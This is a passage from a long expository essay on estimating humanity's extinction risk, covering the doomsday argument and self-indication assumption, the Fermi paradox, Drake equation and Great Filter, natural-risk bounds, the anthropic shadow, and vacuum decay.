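The original doomsday argument would cut the 50% in the top row to one in a million, so counting other civilisations improves the odds a good deal. But the last two rows differ by a factor of several thousand, although both assume two or three threats on average and start from about the same chance of survival. The lower figure is due to the possibility of around thirty threats, which its prior gives a chance of roughly one in 5,600. Almost no civilisation survives thirty threats, so nearly everyone in such a world is born early, and our being born early makes such a world far more probable. Few people could say whether one in 5,600 seems too high to them.

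The universal doomsday argument would still hold if we discovered other civilisations, but the self-indication assumption, which also counts observers in universes that might have existed, cancels it completely. Gerig and colleagues say they disagree about whether to accept the assumption. Olum, its leading defender, had already argued in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* that this kind of reasoning predicts, with very high confidence, that we belong to a civilisation spanning the Galaxy, which we don't. Either almost no civilisations grow that large or the reasoning contains a mistake.

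Simpson claims that his version still works under the self-indication assumption. He imagines many urns of different sizes, each representing a planet, and pools all their balls before drawing one. The chance that the ball came from a given urn is proportional to N, the number of balls in that urn, but each number in the urn then has only a 1/N chance of being the one drawn. These factors cancel, so the chance of drawing a given low number is scaled by 1/μ, where μ is the average number of balls per urn. If the average is large, only a small fraction of the balls have low numbers.

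To turn this into a forecast, Simpson assumes that the sizes of civilisations follow a Pareto distribution, a power law with a minimum size that also describes city populations. He gives the minimum size the Jeffreys prior that Gott used for durations. When he averages over the possible minimum sizes, the result no longer depends on the steepness of the power law, and the posterior for the total number of humans is r/N², the formula behind the popular figure of 17,100 years.

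Simpson assumes 100 billion past births and 140 million births a year, which gives even odds of extinction within about 700 years. This makes the risk in the coming year roughly that year's births divided by all births so far, or 0.14%. He also allows for the number of past births being up to three times higher or lower, which raises the yearly risk to nearly 0.2%. He puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 13%. The yearly rate is a tenth of Gross's, but it is calculated only from numbers of births, so it would be the same if nuclear weapons did not exist.

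The result assumes a smooth power law, which Gerig and colleagues would dispute, since they expect civilisations either to stay on one planet or to become enormous. Simpson also assumes that the total number of observers in the universe is unrelated to the typical size of a civilisation, so if civilisations are larger there must be fewer of them. It seems more natural to suppose that the number of civilisations depends on how many planets are suitable for life. A universe with larger civilisations then has more observers, in proportion to μ, and the self-indication assumption cancels the 1/μ penalty. Neal makes the same point about memories. The chance that someone has yours depends on how many species reach your birth rank, not on how long they last afterwards. If you redo Simpson's calculation this way, r/N² becomes 1/N, and those weights add up to infinity, so the calculation gives no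 forecast.

### What could decide between the rules

One way to choose between the rules is to look for cases where one gives an answer nobody could accept. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) describes a bomb that will destroy the world only if a random number generator, choosing from 1 to 50, produces 47. The future is otherwise safe. If the bomb would hold humanity to 200 billion people and any other number would lead to 200 trillion, the doomsday argument raises the chance of a 47 from 2% to 95%. Bostrom has invented similar cases, including one in which Adam resolves to have a child, and so billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer limps past his cave. By the same reasoning, Adam can be nearly certain that the deer will appear. Bostrom argues that this involves no strange causation, and again that a good method can mislead a few people. The second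 argument is a weak defence of the bomb case, because the objection there is to the 95% itself, before anyone knows whether it is misleading.

Neal's test is whether two people with the same information can agree. Suppose God makes ten women and ten men if a coin lands heads, and ten women and a thousand men if it lands tails, then puts as many as possible into mixed pairs. If the man and woman in a pair each use self-sampling with only their own sex as the reference class, the woman gives heads a probability of 50%, because she was certain to have a partner. The man gives heads 99%, because on tails only one man in a hundred has a partner. They still disagree after sharing everything they know. With self-indication, both give heads 50%. With self-sampling and a reference class of all the men and women, both give heads 98%, but they then need to know about everyone else in the world to agree.

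Betting seems to favour counting observers, at least when the bets can be repeated. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, giving her a drug in between that makes her forget the first waking. Each time she wakes, she can take a bet that wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads. If she gives heads a probability of 1/2, she will refuse, but accepting earns her an average of 50 cents per experiment because she wins the bet twice on tails. People in Olum's numbered rooms would also lose money by betting as though heads were 99% certain, because if God repeated the toss many times, half the people in low-numbered rooms would be in worlds where the coin had landed tails.

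Leslie replies that repeated bets are not a guide to probability when there is only a single universe. He then has to accept that his 99% would become about 50% if God had tossed other coins elsewhere, which is strange. But bets don't settle the case of the presumptuous philosopher, because the result depends on whether you count bettors or tosses. If everyone in the rooms bet on tails before seeing a number, then over many tosses 99% of the bettors would win, but they would win on only half of the tosses.

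Ordinary scientific reasoning gives a reason to doubt the self-indication assumption. Leslie considers a theory, proposed by the astronomer Leonid Marochnik, that planets form only at a certain distance from the centre of the Galaxy, where stars keep pace with the spiral arms. If astronomers had known of this theory before they located the Sun, and then found the Sun at just that distance, most scientists would call it a striking success. But if only one star in a hundred lies at that distance, the self-indication assumption first makes the theory a hundred times less probable than one with planets everywhere, and the discovery only brings it back to even odds. Olum admits that this is quite counterintuitive, but thinks it correct, because the two theories put the same number of observers in our position.

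The 95% chance of a 47 seems worse than either Marochnik's lost credit or the philosopher's certainty, because we understand random number generators much better than prior probabilities for whole universes. This favours basing estimates of extinction on ordinary evidence alone. But anyone unsure of the rule should average over that uncertainty. Even a 10% chance that the 1/N factor belongs in the calculation would raise a 1% probability of Olum's smaller total to 10%.

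## What the silence of the sky says about lifetimes

Astronomers have listened for signals from other civilisations since 1960 and have confirmed none. Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was, given how many stars the Galaxy has. Gross brought up Fermi's question himself in his interview with Ghose, just after estimating humanity's chances at 2% a year, and answered that the others have "killed themselves".

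If he is right, the fate of other civilisations is the closest thing we have to an actuarial table for intelligent species, which Gott complained nobody has. But early death is only one explanation of the silence. How much we can learn about lifetimes from the silence depends on how sure we are that other civilisations existed and that we would have noticed them.

### The Drake equation

In 1961 the radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote the number of civilisations in our Galaxy that we could detect now, N, as a product of seven factors:

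N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

- R is the number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year.
- f_p is the share of stars that have planets.
- n_e is how many habitable planets each of those stars has on average.
- f_l is the fraction of habitable planets on which life starts.
- f_i is the fraction of those on which intelligence evolves.
- f_c is the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable.
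- L is the average number of years for which they stay detectable.

The product of the first six factors is the number of new detectable civilisations per year. Multiplying it by L gives N, the number present at any one time, so doubling L doubles N. In the same way, a town with ten births a year and an average lifespan of 80 years has about 800 inhabitants.

In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) works through the most optimistic case, in which the first six factors all equal one. One civilisation then appears every year, so N equals L in years. The distances below assume that civilisations are spread evenly through a disc 100,000 light years across and 1,000 light years thick.

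| L | Detectable civilisations now | Typical distance to the nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years (the mean lifetime at Gross's 2%) | 50 | 6,000 light years |
| 1,000 years | 1,000 | 1,400 light years |
| 10,000 years | 10,000 | 500 light years |
| 1 million years | 1 million | 100 light years |

If L is 1,000 years, Crawford thinks our searches could easily have missed the nearest civilisation, so the lack of signals is compatible even with his generous assumptions. The lack of visitors is harder to explain. At one new civilisation a year, about ten billion would have arisen over the Galaxy's history, yet none seems to have taken over the Earth, since life here has evolved without interruption for billions of years. A short L explains why nobody is transmitting now, but explaining the lack of visitors also requires that practically none of those ten billion ever spread to other stars.

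### A limit of 5,000 years

Rahvar and Rouhani turn the equation round and use the silence to limit L. Their calculation has five steps:

1. They leave out short-lived massive stars and the crowded centre of the Galaxy, and adopt a round figure of a million Earth-like habitable planets.
2. They assume that every one of these planets produces a technological civilisation, once. They argue that the chemical ingredients of life are common in space, that life started early on Earth, and that evolution tends towards greater complexity.
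3. A planet like the Earth can support life for about 5 billion years, so the chance that its one civilisation exists at a given moment is L divided by 5 billion.
4. The expected number of civilisations is therefore a million times that, or L/5,000.
5. We know of no civilisation but our own, so they require the expected number to be at most one, which makes L at most 5,000 years.

They call the result "not a prediction but a constraint". It depends on the second step. If only one suitable planet in a thousand produces a civilisation, the limit rises to 5 million years. If f is that fraction, the silence restricts only the product f × L, so drawing any conclusion from it about the lifetime L requires assuming a value for f.

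The limit depends just as much on the number of planets. Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to 10 million plausible, and across that range the limit falls from 50,000 years to 500. The limit is also not sharp, because even when the expected number of other civilisations is one, there is a 37% chance that there are none. That chance falls below 5% only when the expected number reaches three, which requires a lifetime of 15,000 years.

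They support the bound with an argument about our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light has had time to reach us. They note that signals take up to 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, and mistakenly conclude that we have access to its whole history over that period and should now be receiving signals from anyone who broadcast during it. Light arriving today from a star 30,000 light years away shows us that star only as it was 30,000 years ago. If a civilisation there broadcast for a thousand years and fell silent 60,000 years ago, its last signals passed the Earth 30,000 years ago.

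Grimaldi, Tellis and Drake (2018), in *Area Coverage of Expanding E.T. Signals in the Galaxy*, calculated that the number of transmissions arriving at Earth equals N, the number of civilisations transmitting now. Some of these transmissions may come from civilisations that died long ago, while signals from some living ones are still on their way. Allowing for the travel time of light therefore does not change the 5,000-year limit. If we really had a complete record, we should be hearing all twenty civilisations that Rahvar and Rouhani would expect to have arisen in the past 100,000 years, however briefly each lasted, and short lifetimes would no longer explain the silence.

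Their paper weakens the bound in another way. They estimate that two civilisations in the same Galaxy would need to last at least 100,000 years to make contact, and conclude that lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years are "fully consistent" with the silence. With a lifetime of 100,000 years, their formula gives twenty civilisations existing at once. The 5,000-year limit therefore holds only if we would have noticed a civilisation anywhere in the Galaxy, and they don't think we would.

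### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson starts from the lack of alien visitors. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and he expects some of our descendants to do the same among the stars, even if most prefer to stay at home. *Where Are They?* (Bostrom, 2008) estimates that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the Galaxy within a couple of million years. One expansionist civilisation would be enough to do this, yet we see no trace of one around any star.

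In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) concludes that at least one step between dead matter and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely improbable. His steps run from a suitable star system through self-reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life and tool-using animals with big brains to our present stage, and then to expansion. If the improbable step is in our past, we have already been lucky and could still expand. If it lies between us and expansion, almost every civilisation that reaches our stage goes no further. Gott also thought colonisation of the Galaxy very improbable, but he based this on counting people, and Hanson points out that the Great Filter argument doesn't need that reasoning.

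The filter could also be spread over many steps. Hanson calculates that eleven steps, each with odds of about one in a hundred, would be enough to explain the silence, because their combined odds are one in 10^22, or roughly one success among all the stars in the observable universe. One of his steps is that humanity avoids destroying itself in the near future. Even if we have passed the other ten, our chance of passing that one would be only about 1%.

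He thinks most of the filter probably lies in the evolution of life and intelligence. Hanson uses a puzzle about locks to answer the objection that life started soon after the Earth cooled, which suggests that the first step was easy. You have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and on average they would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You will almost always fail. But when you succeed, the last three locks take an average of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, so the timing hardly shows that the fifth lock is a hundred times harder than the third. Only planets on which every step succeeded in time have observers, so the Earth's history is poor evidence for the second of Rahvar and Rouhani's steps.

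For the same reason, Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile. Suppose you give a 60% chance that the filter is the origin of life, 30% that it is a later step we have already passed, and 10% that it is still ahead. Finding microbes on Mars that had arisen independently of life on Earth would nearly rule out the first possibility and raise the chance that the filter is ahead to about 25%. Finding the fossil of an animal with a backbone would nearly rule out the second as well, so the filter would almost certainly be ahead of us. Independent origin matters because rocks thrown up by impacts could have carried life from one planet to the other.

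Gross places the filter ahead of us, but nuclear war could be that filter only if it destroyed nearly every civilisation. If all ten billion civilisations in Crawford's optimistic case faced a constant 2% yearly risk of extinction, only about 17 would last a thousand years. But if one in a thousand got rid of its weapons early, ten million would survive, and any of them could have spread. Repeated collapse and recovery wouldn't explain the silence either. Bostrom notes that some planets are billions of years older than the Earth, so their inhabitants could have failed a thousand times and still reached us hundreds of millions of years ago. Since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, it is a weak candidate for the filter, however dangerous it is to us.

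A filter ahead of us need not kill anyone, either. Travel between the stars may be much harder than it looks. In that case, Hanson says, we could have good chances of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar system.

### Why an empty Galaxy might be no surprise

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the silence looks puzzling mainly because people put single best guesses into the Drake equation. They illustrate the mistake with nine made-up factors, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 0.2. If you use the average, 0.1, for all nine, the chance of a civilisation at any given star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. If you instead draw each factor at random from its range, 21% of galaxies are empty. A factor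 can be at most twice its average but can be a hundred or a thousand times smaller, and a few very low factors are enough to empty a galaxy.

They then gave each real factor a range that reflects present knowledge. For L they used 100 years to 10 billion. The origin of life has by far the widest range, because nobody knows how it happened. They set the typical rate at one origin per habitable planet but let it vary with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean of N was 27 million and the median was 0.32, with a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

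Sandberg and colleagues also recombined the estimates that other scientists had published for each factor, and still got a 30% chance that we are alone. Their result therefore doesn't depend entirely on their own pessimism about chemistry, although 50 orders of magnitude could reasonably seem excessive.

Taking the silence into account raises the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy from 52% to between 53% and 99.6%. The low figure uses only searches of nearby stars for signals, and the high one uses the fact that nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy. The median for L, the time a civilization stays detectable, is a million years before the update and at least 450,000 after it, while the median for the chance that life starts falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct.

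Suppose, as a simplification, that civilisations are either common or rare and either short-lived or long-lived, with short and long lifetimes equally likely. Suppose also that we would have noticed them only if they were both common and long-lived. The silence rules out that combination, and how much this raises the odds of short lifetimes depends on how probable you thought it was that civilisations are common.

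| Chance that civilisations are common | Chance of short lifetimes before the silence | After |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 50% | 53% |

Rahvar and Rouhani belong in the top row because of their assumption about life and intelligence. Sandberg and colleagues are near the bottom, and say their conclusion would fail if the uncertainty about the steps that led to us shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding life that arose independently on Mars would remove much of that uncertainty, so they and Hanson can agree that it would be bad news.

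The silence of the sky adds little to the case for pessimism, but their reply isn't a reason for optimism either. Anyone who accepts Gross's 2% because of arsenals and broken treaties still has no reason to lower it.

### Sixty-five years of listening

Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, also find the silence unsurprising, but for a different reason. They argue that there may be other civilisations that we have had little chance to hear. In their model, each habitable planet moves at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life, and a "space age" in which its inhabitants send and receive signals. They assume that we could detect these signals from up to 500 light years away. For contact to occur, the signals must have reached us during the 65 years in which we have been able to hear them.

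In one example, a fifth of stars have a habitable planet, evolution takes about as long as it did on Earth, and a space age lasts 1,000 years on average, which gives a 23% chance of contact. If intelligent species and space-age civilisations are much less likely to be wiped out, the upper bound on that chance rises to 100%. Since nobody knows the right values, Spahn and Teufl assumed several different shares of stars with habitable planets and tried 100,000 random combinations of the other values for each. With the highest share, 60%, the median chance of contact was below 42%, and it was below 6% when evolution took about as long as it did on Earth. In some combinations, contact remained unlikely even with space ages of 10,000 years.

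These medians depend on ranges that Spahn and Teufl admit are arbitrary, so they are not estimates of the actual chance of contact. The model also leaves out settlement of other planets, so it doesn't explain the lack of visitors. Among the combinations in which silence is expected, short space ages are more common than long ones. The silence is therefore still some evidence for short lifetimes, which fits the weak effect that Sandberg and colleagues found.

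The range of our instruments makes a bigger difference to the 5,000-year limit. Rahvar and Rouhani give the Galaxy a radius of 30,000 light years. If we could detect signals only from within 500 light years, we would cover about one part in 3,600 of its disc, and their formula would allow lifetimes of up to about 18 million years. Even 500 light years is generous for accidental radio leakage like ours, which Spahn and Teufl think would be detectable only from less than ten light years away.

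### Detectable and alive

L measures how long a civilisation is detectable, and a species can survive far longer than that. Humans existed for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone built a radio transmitter. Rahvar and Rouhani count a civilisation as ended if it falls back to a pre-technological state, so their limit, even taken at face value, applies to technological civilisation, not to the species.

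Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures for our civilisation over 1,000 years. Each year technology grows and resources shrink. If the resources run out or a random disaster strikes, the civilisation collapses, stays dormant for some decades and then starts again with part of its resources restored. They measured the duty cycle, the fraction of time the civilisation is active, and multiplied it by the length of the period to get an effective L.

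Three of the futures were active at least 99% of the time, and the other seven collapsed in every run. The worst, a low-impact society short of resources, collapsed between six and seven times on average and was active 38% of the time. Its effective L is 380 years, although people are alive for all 1,000 years. Blanco and colleagues chose the settings to fit written scenarios, not measurements, so the simulation shows how much L can differ from survival time, but not how likely any of these futures is.

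They also suggest that civilisations with low duty cycles could explain the silence, but their own numbers make this doubtful. Being active 38% of the time cuts N by less than a factor of three, while the published estimates of N that Sandberg and colleagues collected span eleven orders of magnitude. Intermittent civilisations would also have plenty of time to spread between collapses.

A civilisation's traces can last much longer than the civilisation itself. Blanco and colleagues note that carbon tetrafluoride, an industrial gas, stays in the air for about 50,000 years, and that satellites in high orbits may last for tens of thousands of years. A civilisation that destroyed itself after a century could in principle remain detectable for 500 times its lifetime. If such traces are common, early death becomes a weaker explanation for the silence, though the telescopes that could look for these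 gases on Earth-like planets are still being planned.

Civilisations might also disappear from view because they are doing well. Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, assumes that we can recognise technology only within a certain range, from the weakest signals we could pick up to methods so advanced that we wouldn't know what to look for. If the top of the range is a million times the bottom, a civilisation crosses it in about twenty doublings of its technology. It would stay detectable for about 2,000 years if its technology doubled every 100 years, but for only about a century if it doubled every five years, a pace Garrett links to the early age of AI.

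The Earth has already begun to change in this way. Until about 1990 a small number of powerful analogue transmitters dominated its radio output, and since then many weak digital devices have replaced them. Garrett concedes that some signs would outlast the window, such as the waste heat of enormous structures around a star, which doesn't depend on the technology inside them. But a civilisation that built nothing on that scale could stop producing detectable signals after a century and still survive for a million years.

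## Natural and cosmic dangers

For natural dangers such as asteroids, volcanoes and new diseases, humanity's past is better evidence than our failure to detect alien civilizations. These dangers have never killed everyone, and *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this fact to calculate an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes.

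### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered the total risk of human extinction from natural causes, because a list of known dangers would leave out any that nobody has thought of. They assumed a constant extinction rate μ, so the chance of our species surviving for at least t years is e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If μ were 1 in 14,000 a year, our species would have had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long. If μ were 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten. They regard the higher rate as almost impossible and the lower one as unlikely.

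An earlier starting point makes the limits stricter:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk with a one-in-a-million chance of survival | Yearly risk with a one-in-ten chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 255,000 |
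| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 145,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

The one-in-a-million figure is the probability of the record if the rate were 1 in 14,000. As with Gott's 95%, turning it into a probability for the rate itself requires a prior, but here the evidence is strong enough to outweigh almost any prior. Someone who began 99.9% sure that the rate was 1 in 14,000, and gave the other 0.1% to a rate near zero, would end up 99.9% sure that the rate was near zero.

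The bottom row is less reliable than the top one. The genus has lasted two million years because one of its branches led to us, but *Homo habilis*, *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals all died out. A group of species normally outlives any one of its members, so the genus's record understates the risk to a single species.

These limits can be checked against the extinction rates of other species. The highest fossil estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. Hominins (humans and their closest extinct relatives) typically lasted 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If those figures are half-lives, the yearly risk was between 1 in 0.9 million and 1 in 1.4 million. Our own lineage probably drove some of these relatives to extinction, so these rates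 may include some early human-made risk.

The known catastrophes are also rare enough to fit the 1-in-87,000 limit. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once in 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. One recent estimate is that supervolcanoes erupt more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material once every 17,000 years, which would exceed the limit if every such eruption wiped out humanity. But communities in South Africa thrived through the largest eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at that time.

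### What this leaves for human causes

Even at 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of natural extinction in the next century would be only 0.7%, and at 1 in 87,000 it would be 0.11%. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction this century well above 1% must therefore blame dangers that our ancestors did not face, or old dangers that people have made much worse. For example, the claim that natural diseases have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the species each year implies that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14.

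Humanity's long survival doesn't put a limit on the risk from new dangers such as nuclear war, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer a rough comparison. If Kennedy was right that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in war, and if one nuclear war in 1,000 would kill everyone, the risk of extinction in 1962 was about 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their most cautious limit on the yearly risk from natural causes.

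However, the comparison uses the worst year of the nuclear age. Spread over the 81 years since 1945, the same risk comes to about 1 in 240,000 a year, which is below the 1-in-87,000 limit. Other crises would add to it, but the calculation does not show that nuclear weapons have threatened the species more than nature has, so the case for large human-made risks has to rest on evidence about those risks.

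### The anthropic shadow

No one can find evidence that their own species has died out. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this selection effect makes the past look safer than it was.

Suppose that a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in any given million years, and that intelligent life or its ancestors have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Of a thousand such planets, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 do, and 50 of them keep their inhabitants. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. Geologists who pooled these 550 records would put the risk at 9%, too low by a factor of 5.5. In general, if P is the chance of the event and Q the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors who find one in their past is

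PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

The deadlier the event, the more the historical record underestimates its risk. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in the record for an event that nobody survives. They call the missing part of history the anthropic shadow. It affects risk estimates for impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and extreme solar flares when those estimates rely mainly on traces left on the Earth. For example, most of the largest known craters are very old. Astronomers can avoid the problem for asteroids by counting them with telescopes.

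Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning is incomplete because the survival of life is also evidence about the risk. To see how, suppose the example covers eleven periods of a million years each and includes two kinds of planet. The chance of an eruption in each period is 50% on the dangerous kind and one in eleven on the milder kind. Eruptions are equally deadly on both.

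| | Dangerous planets | Milder planets |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Still inhabited after eleven periods | 1,393 | 391,000 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 537 | 38,600 |

Among inhabited planets, 39% of the dangerous kind have a history of one eruption in eleven periods, compared with 10% of the milder kind. The shadow therefore favours the dangerous kind by about four to one. But milder planets are 281 times as likely to be inhabited, so the odds are 72 to 1 that an inhabited planet with this history is mild. Its geologists can take the observed rate of one in eleven at face value.

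This answer assumes that both kinds of planet exist. If every planet were of the same unknown kind, the answer would depend on whether your existence is evidence for theories with more observers. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the odds would stay at 4 to 1 in favour of danger. Adding the self-indication assumption would change them to 72 to 1 against it.

Thomas argues against the anthropic shadow by comparing Jack, who lives on Earth, with Jill, a Martian whose existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes. Jill can use Earth's volcanic record without correction. Jack knows everything she does, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that difference should change anyone's estimate of volcanic risk. Defenders of the shadow have to explain why the two should still disagree after sharing all their evidence, which is hard to do.

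Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure the survivorship bias known as the anthropic shadow by adding to their model the time a species needs before it can study its own past. If a species has a constant chance of developing that ability each year, their upper limits on the yearly risk of natural extinction rise by less than a factor of two, from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 53,000 and from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000. The correction is small because, if the extinction rate were high, only species that developed science unusually fast would survive long enough to study their past. If extinction typically came within 1,000 years, those few species would find a record about 1,000 years long, far shorter than humanity's 200,000.

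The correction becomes severe only if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop. In that case every scientist would find a long record of human survival, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed delay is implausible, since some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

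Thomas goes further, arguing that no correction is necessary. The full evidence is that the species has survived to the present and has developed science by now. The chance of both is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that science arises within t years. The second factor doesn't depend on the extinction rate μ, so it cancels when different rates are compared. With or without the correction, the limit on natural risk hardly changes.

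In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) accepts the anthropic shadow and estimates a larger effect, with the Earth's expected habitable future cut by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases. That would still leave millions of years. He worries more that a catastrophe might be long overdue, so that a surprisingly small human action could set it off. This could apply to dangers that build up over time, as pressure does under a volcano, but not to those whose chance of occurring stays the same from year to year.

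### Vacuum decay and the age of the Earth

Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a tiny bubble of a lower state could form by chance and expand at almost the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Physicists call this vacuum decay. Light from the bubble would arrive barely ahead of the bubble itself, so astronomers anywhere in the universe would see no trace of one until the last moment.

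Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a way to put an upper limit on this risk without relying on our own survival. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, rather late compared with other habitable planets. If bubbles often sterilised regions of space, few regions would remain intact for that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The distribution of formation dates that observers should expect to find is given by the formation rate of habitable planets at each time t, multiplied by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between such events in a region.

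If cosmic catastrophes destroyed planets after an average of 2.5 billion years, only 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. If the average were 1.1 billion years, only one in 1,000 would. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the risk of such a catastrophe below about one in a billion a year, or about one in 10 million a century.

The first version of the argument also covered many other cosmic dangers. Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, showed that this was a mistake. An asteroid can sterilise a planet only after the planet exists. Whether a planet forms early or late, it has the same chance of remaining habitable for 4.6 billion years after it forms, so the Earth's formation date cannot be used to estimate the risk from asteroids. Vacuum decay is different because it would also destroy places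 where planets had yet to form.

Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent in a revised version and used other evidence to assess the remaining dangers. For example, some physicists had worried that a particle collision could create a black hole or a lump of exotic matter that would swallow a planet. But this hasn't happened to any of the planets from Mercury to Neptune in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old.

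Tegmark and Bostrom's limit also applies to particle accelerators, which reproduce collisions that cosmic rays cause naturally. A safety report on the Brookhaven accelerator in New York suggested that the relevant collisions happen at least 1,000 times as often in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this figure with their limit to get a yearly risk from accelerators of at most one in a trillion, which they called reassuringly small. Kent pointed out that the report's most conservative assumptions supported a factor of only 10, and that even a one-in-a-trillion risk might be too high when every future generation is at stake.

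Thomas applies the same criticism here as to the 2019 paper. If survival counts as evidence, the 13.7 billion years without a bubble in our region imply that τ is above about 4.5 billion years, compared with Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of 2.5 billion at the same confidence level. Their indirect method gives a weaker limit, but it convinces people who reject the argument from survival.

### Why the universe might have to decay

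These limits allow the universe to last for ever, but the Canadian physicist Don Page thinks it probably can't, for reasons unrelated to bubbles themselves. His argument in *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?* (2006) starts from the accelerating expansion of the universe. Astronomers attribute this acceleration to dark energy, an energy of empty space that may stay constant for ever.

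People depend on stars, which will eventually burn out, so any given region of the universe contains a finite number of ordinary observers. But random fluctuations in empty space have a tiny chance of briefly producing an observer with false memories, which cosmologists call a Boltzmann brain. A universe that lasted forever would eventually produce infinitely many of them, so they would far outnumber ordinary observers. Almost all of them would have jumbled experiences, unlike our orderly ones. Page concludes that if we are typical observers, the universe must end before Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers.

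He then calculates how fast it has to decay. Once dark energy dominates, space expands at a constant rate H, and the volume of any region grows as e^(3Ht). Let A be the rate at which bubbles form per unit of volume and time. A point survives only if no bubble has formed anywhere close enough for its edge to have arrived. The size of that past region, counted in both space and time, eventually grows by 4π/(3H³) for each unit of time, so the chance of survival falls as e^(−4πAt/3H³). For the surviving volume to shrink rather than grow, the decay has to beat the expansion:

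4πA/(3H³) > 3H, or A > 9H⁴/(4π).

With cautious values for the expansion, the universe has a half-life of at most 19 billion years. The chance of decay today would be at least 1 in 96 billion a year. Page translates that into an average of seven deaths a century in a population of seven billion, although a decay would kill everyone at once. A follow-up paper, *Is Our Universe Decaying at an Astronomical Rate?*, adds as consolation that the end would come too quickly for any pain to reach our brains and would leave no grieving survivors.

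Page lists serious problems with his own argument. In one possible mechanism, the decay rate depends on the mass of a hypothetical particle called the gravitino, which would have to lie within a range only 0.6% wide. The need for observers can explain why the universe doesn't decay much faster than this, but not why it doesn't decay more slowly. In *Possible Anthropic Support for a Decaying Universe*, Page (2009) suggests a way of weighting observations that would favour short-lived universes and so explain the coincidence, but he remains rather sceptical of it.

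Physicists can now estimate the vacuum's lifetime independently, because its stability depends partly on the mass of the Higgs particle, discovered in 2012. In 2018, Anders Andreassen, William Frost and Matthew Schwartz used measured particle masses to calculate that the vacuum would last about 10^139 years. The error range covers many powers of ten, and the calculation assumes that no undiscovered particles affect the result. But nothing in known physics suggests decay within 20 billion years, so Page's figure depends entirely on the argument about typical observers.

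### An end of time

*Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues, 2010) gives an even shorter figure. Inflation is a burst of extremely rapid expansion that most cosmologists think took place in the early universe. *Time Since the Beginning* explains that the state of matter driving inflation decays like a radioactive substance, but in nearly all working models the remainder expands faster than it decays. Inflation therefore always continues somewhere, and it produces new universes like ours without end.

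In such a world, everything possible happens infinitely often. Infinitely many people win the lottery and infinitely many lose, so counting winners and losers can't show that winning is unlikely. Cosmologists usually avoid this problem with a cutoff, counting only the events inside some finite part of space and time and defining an event's probability as its share of the total.

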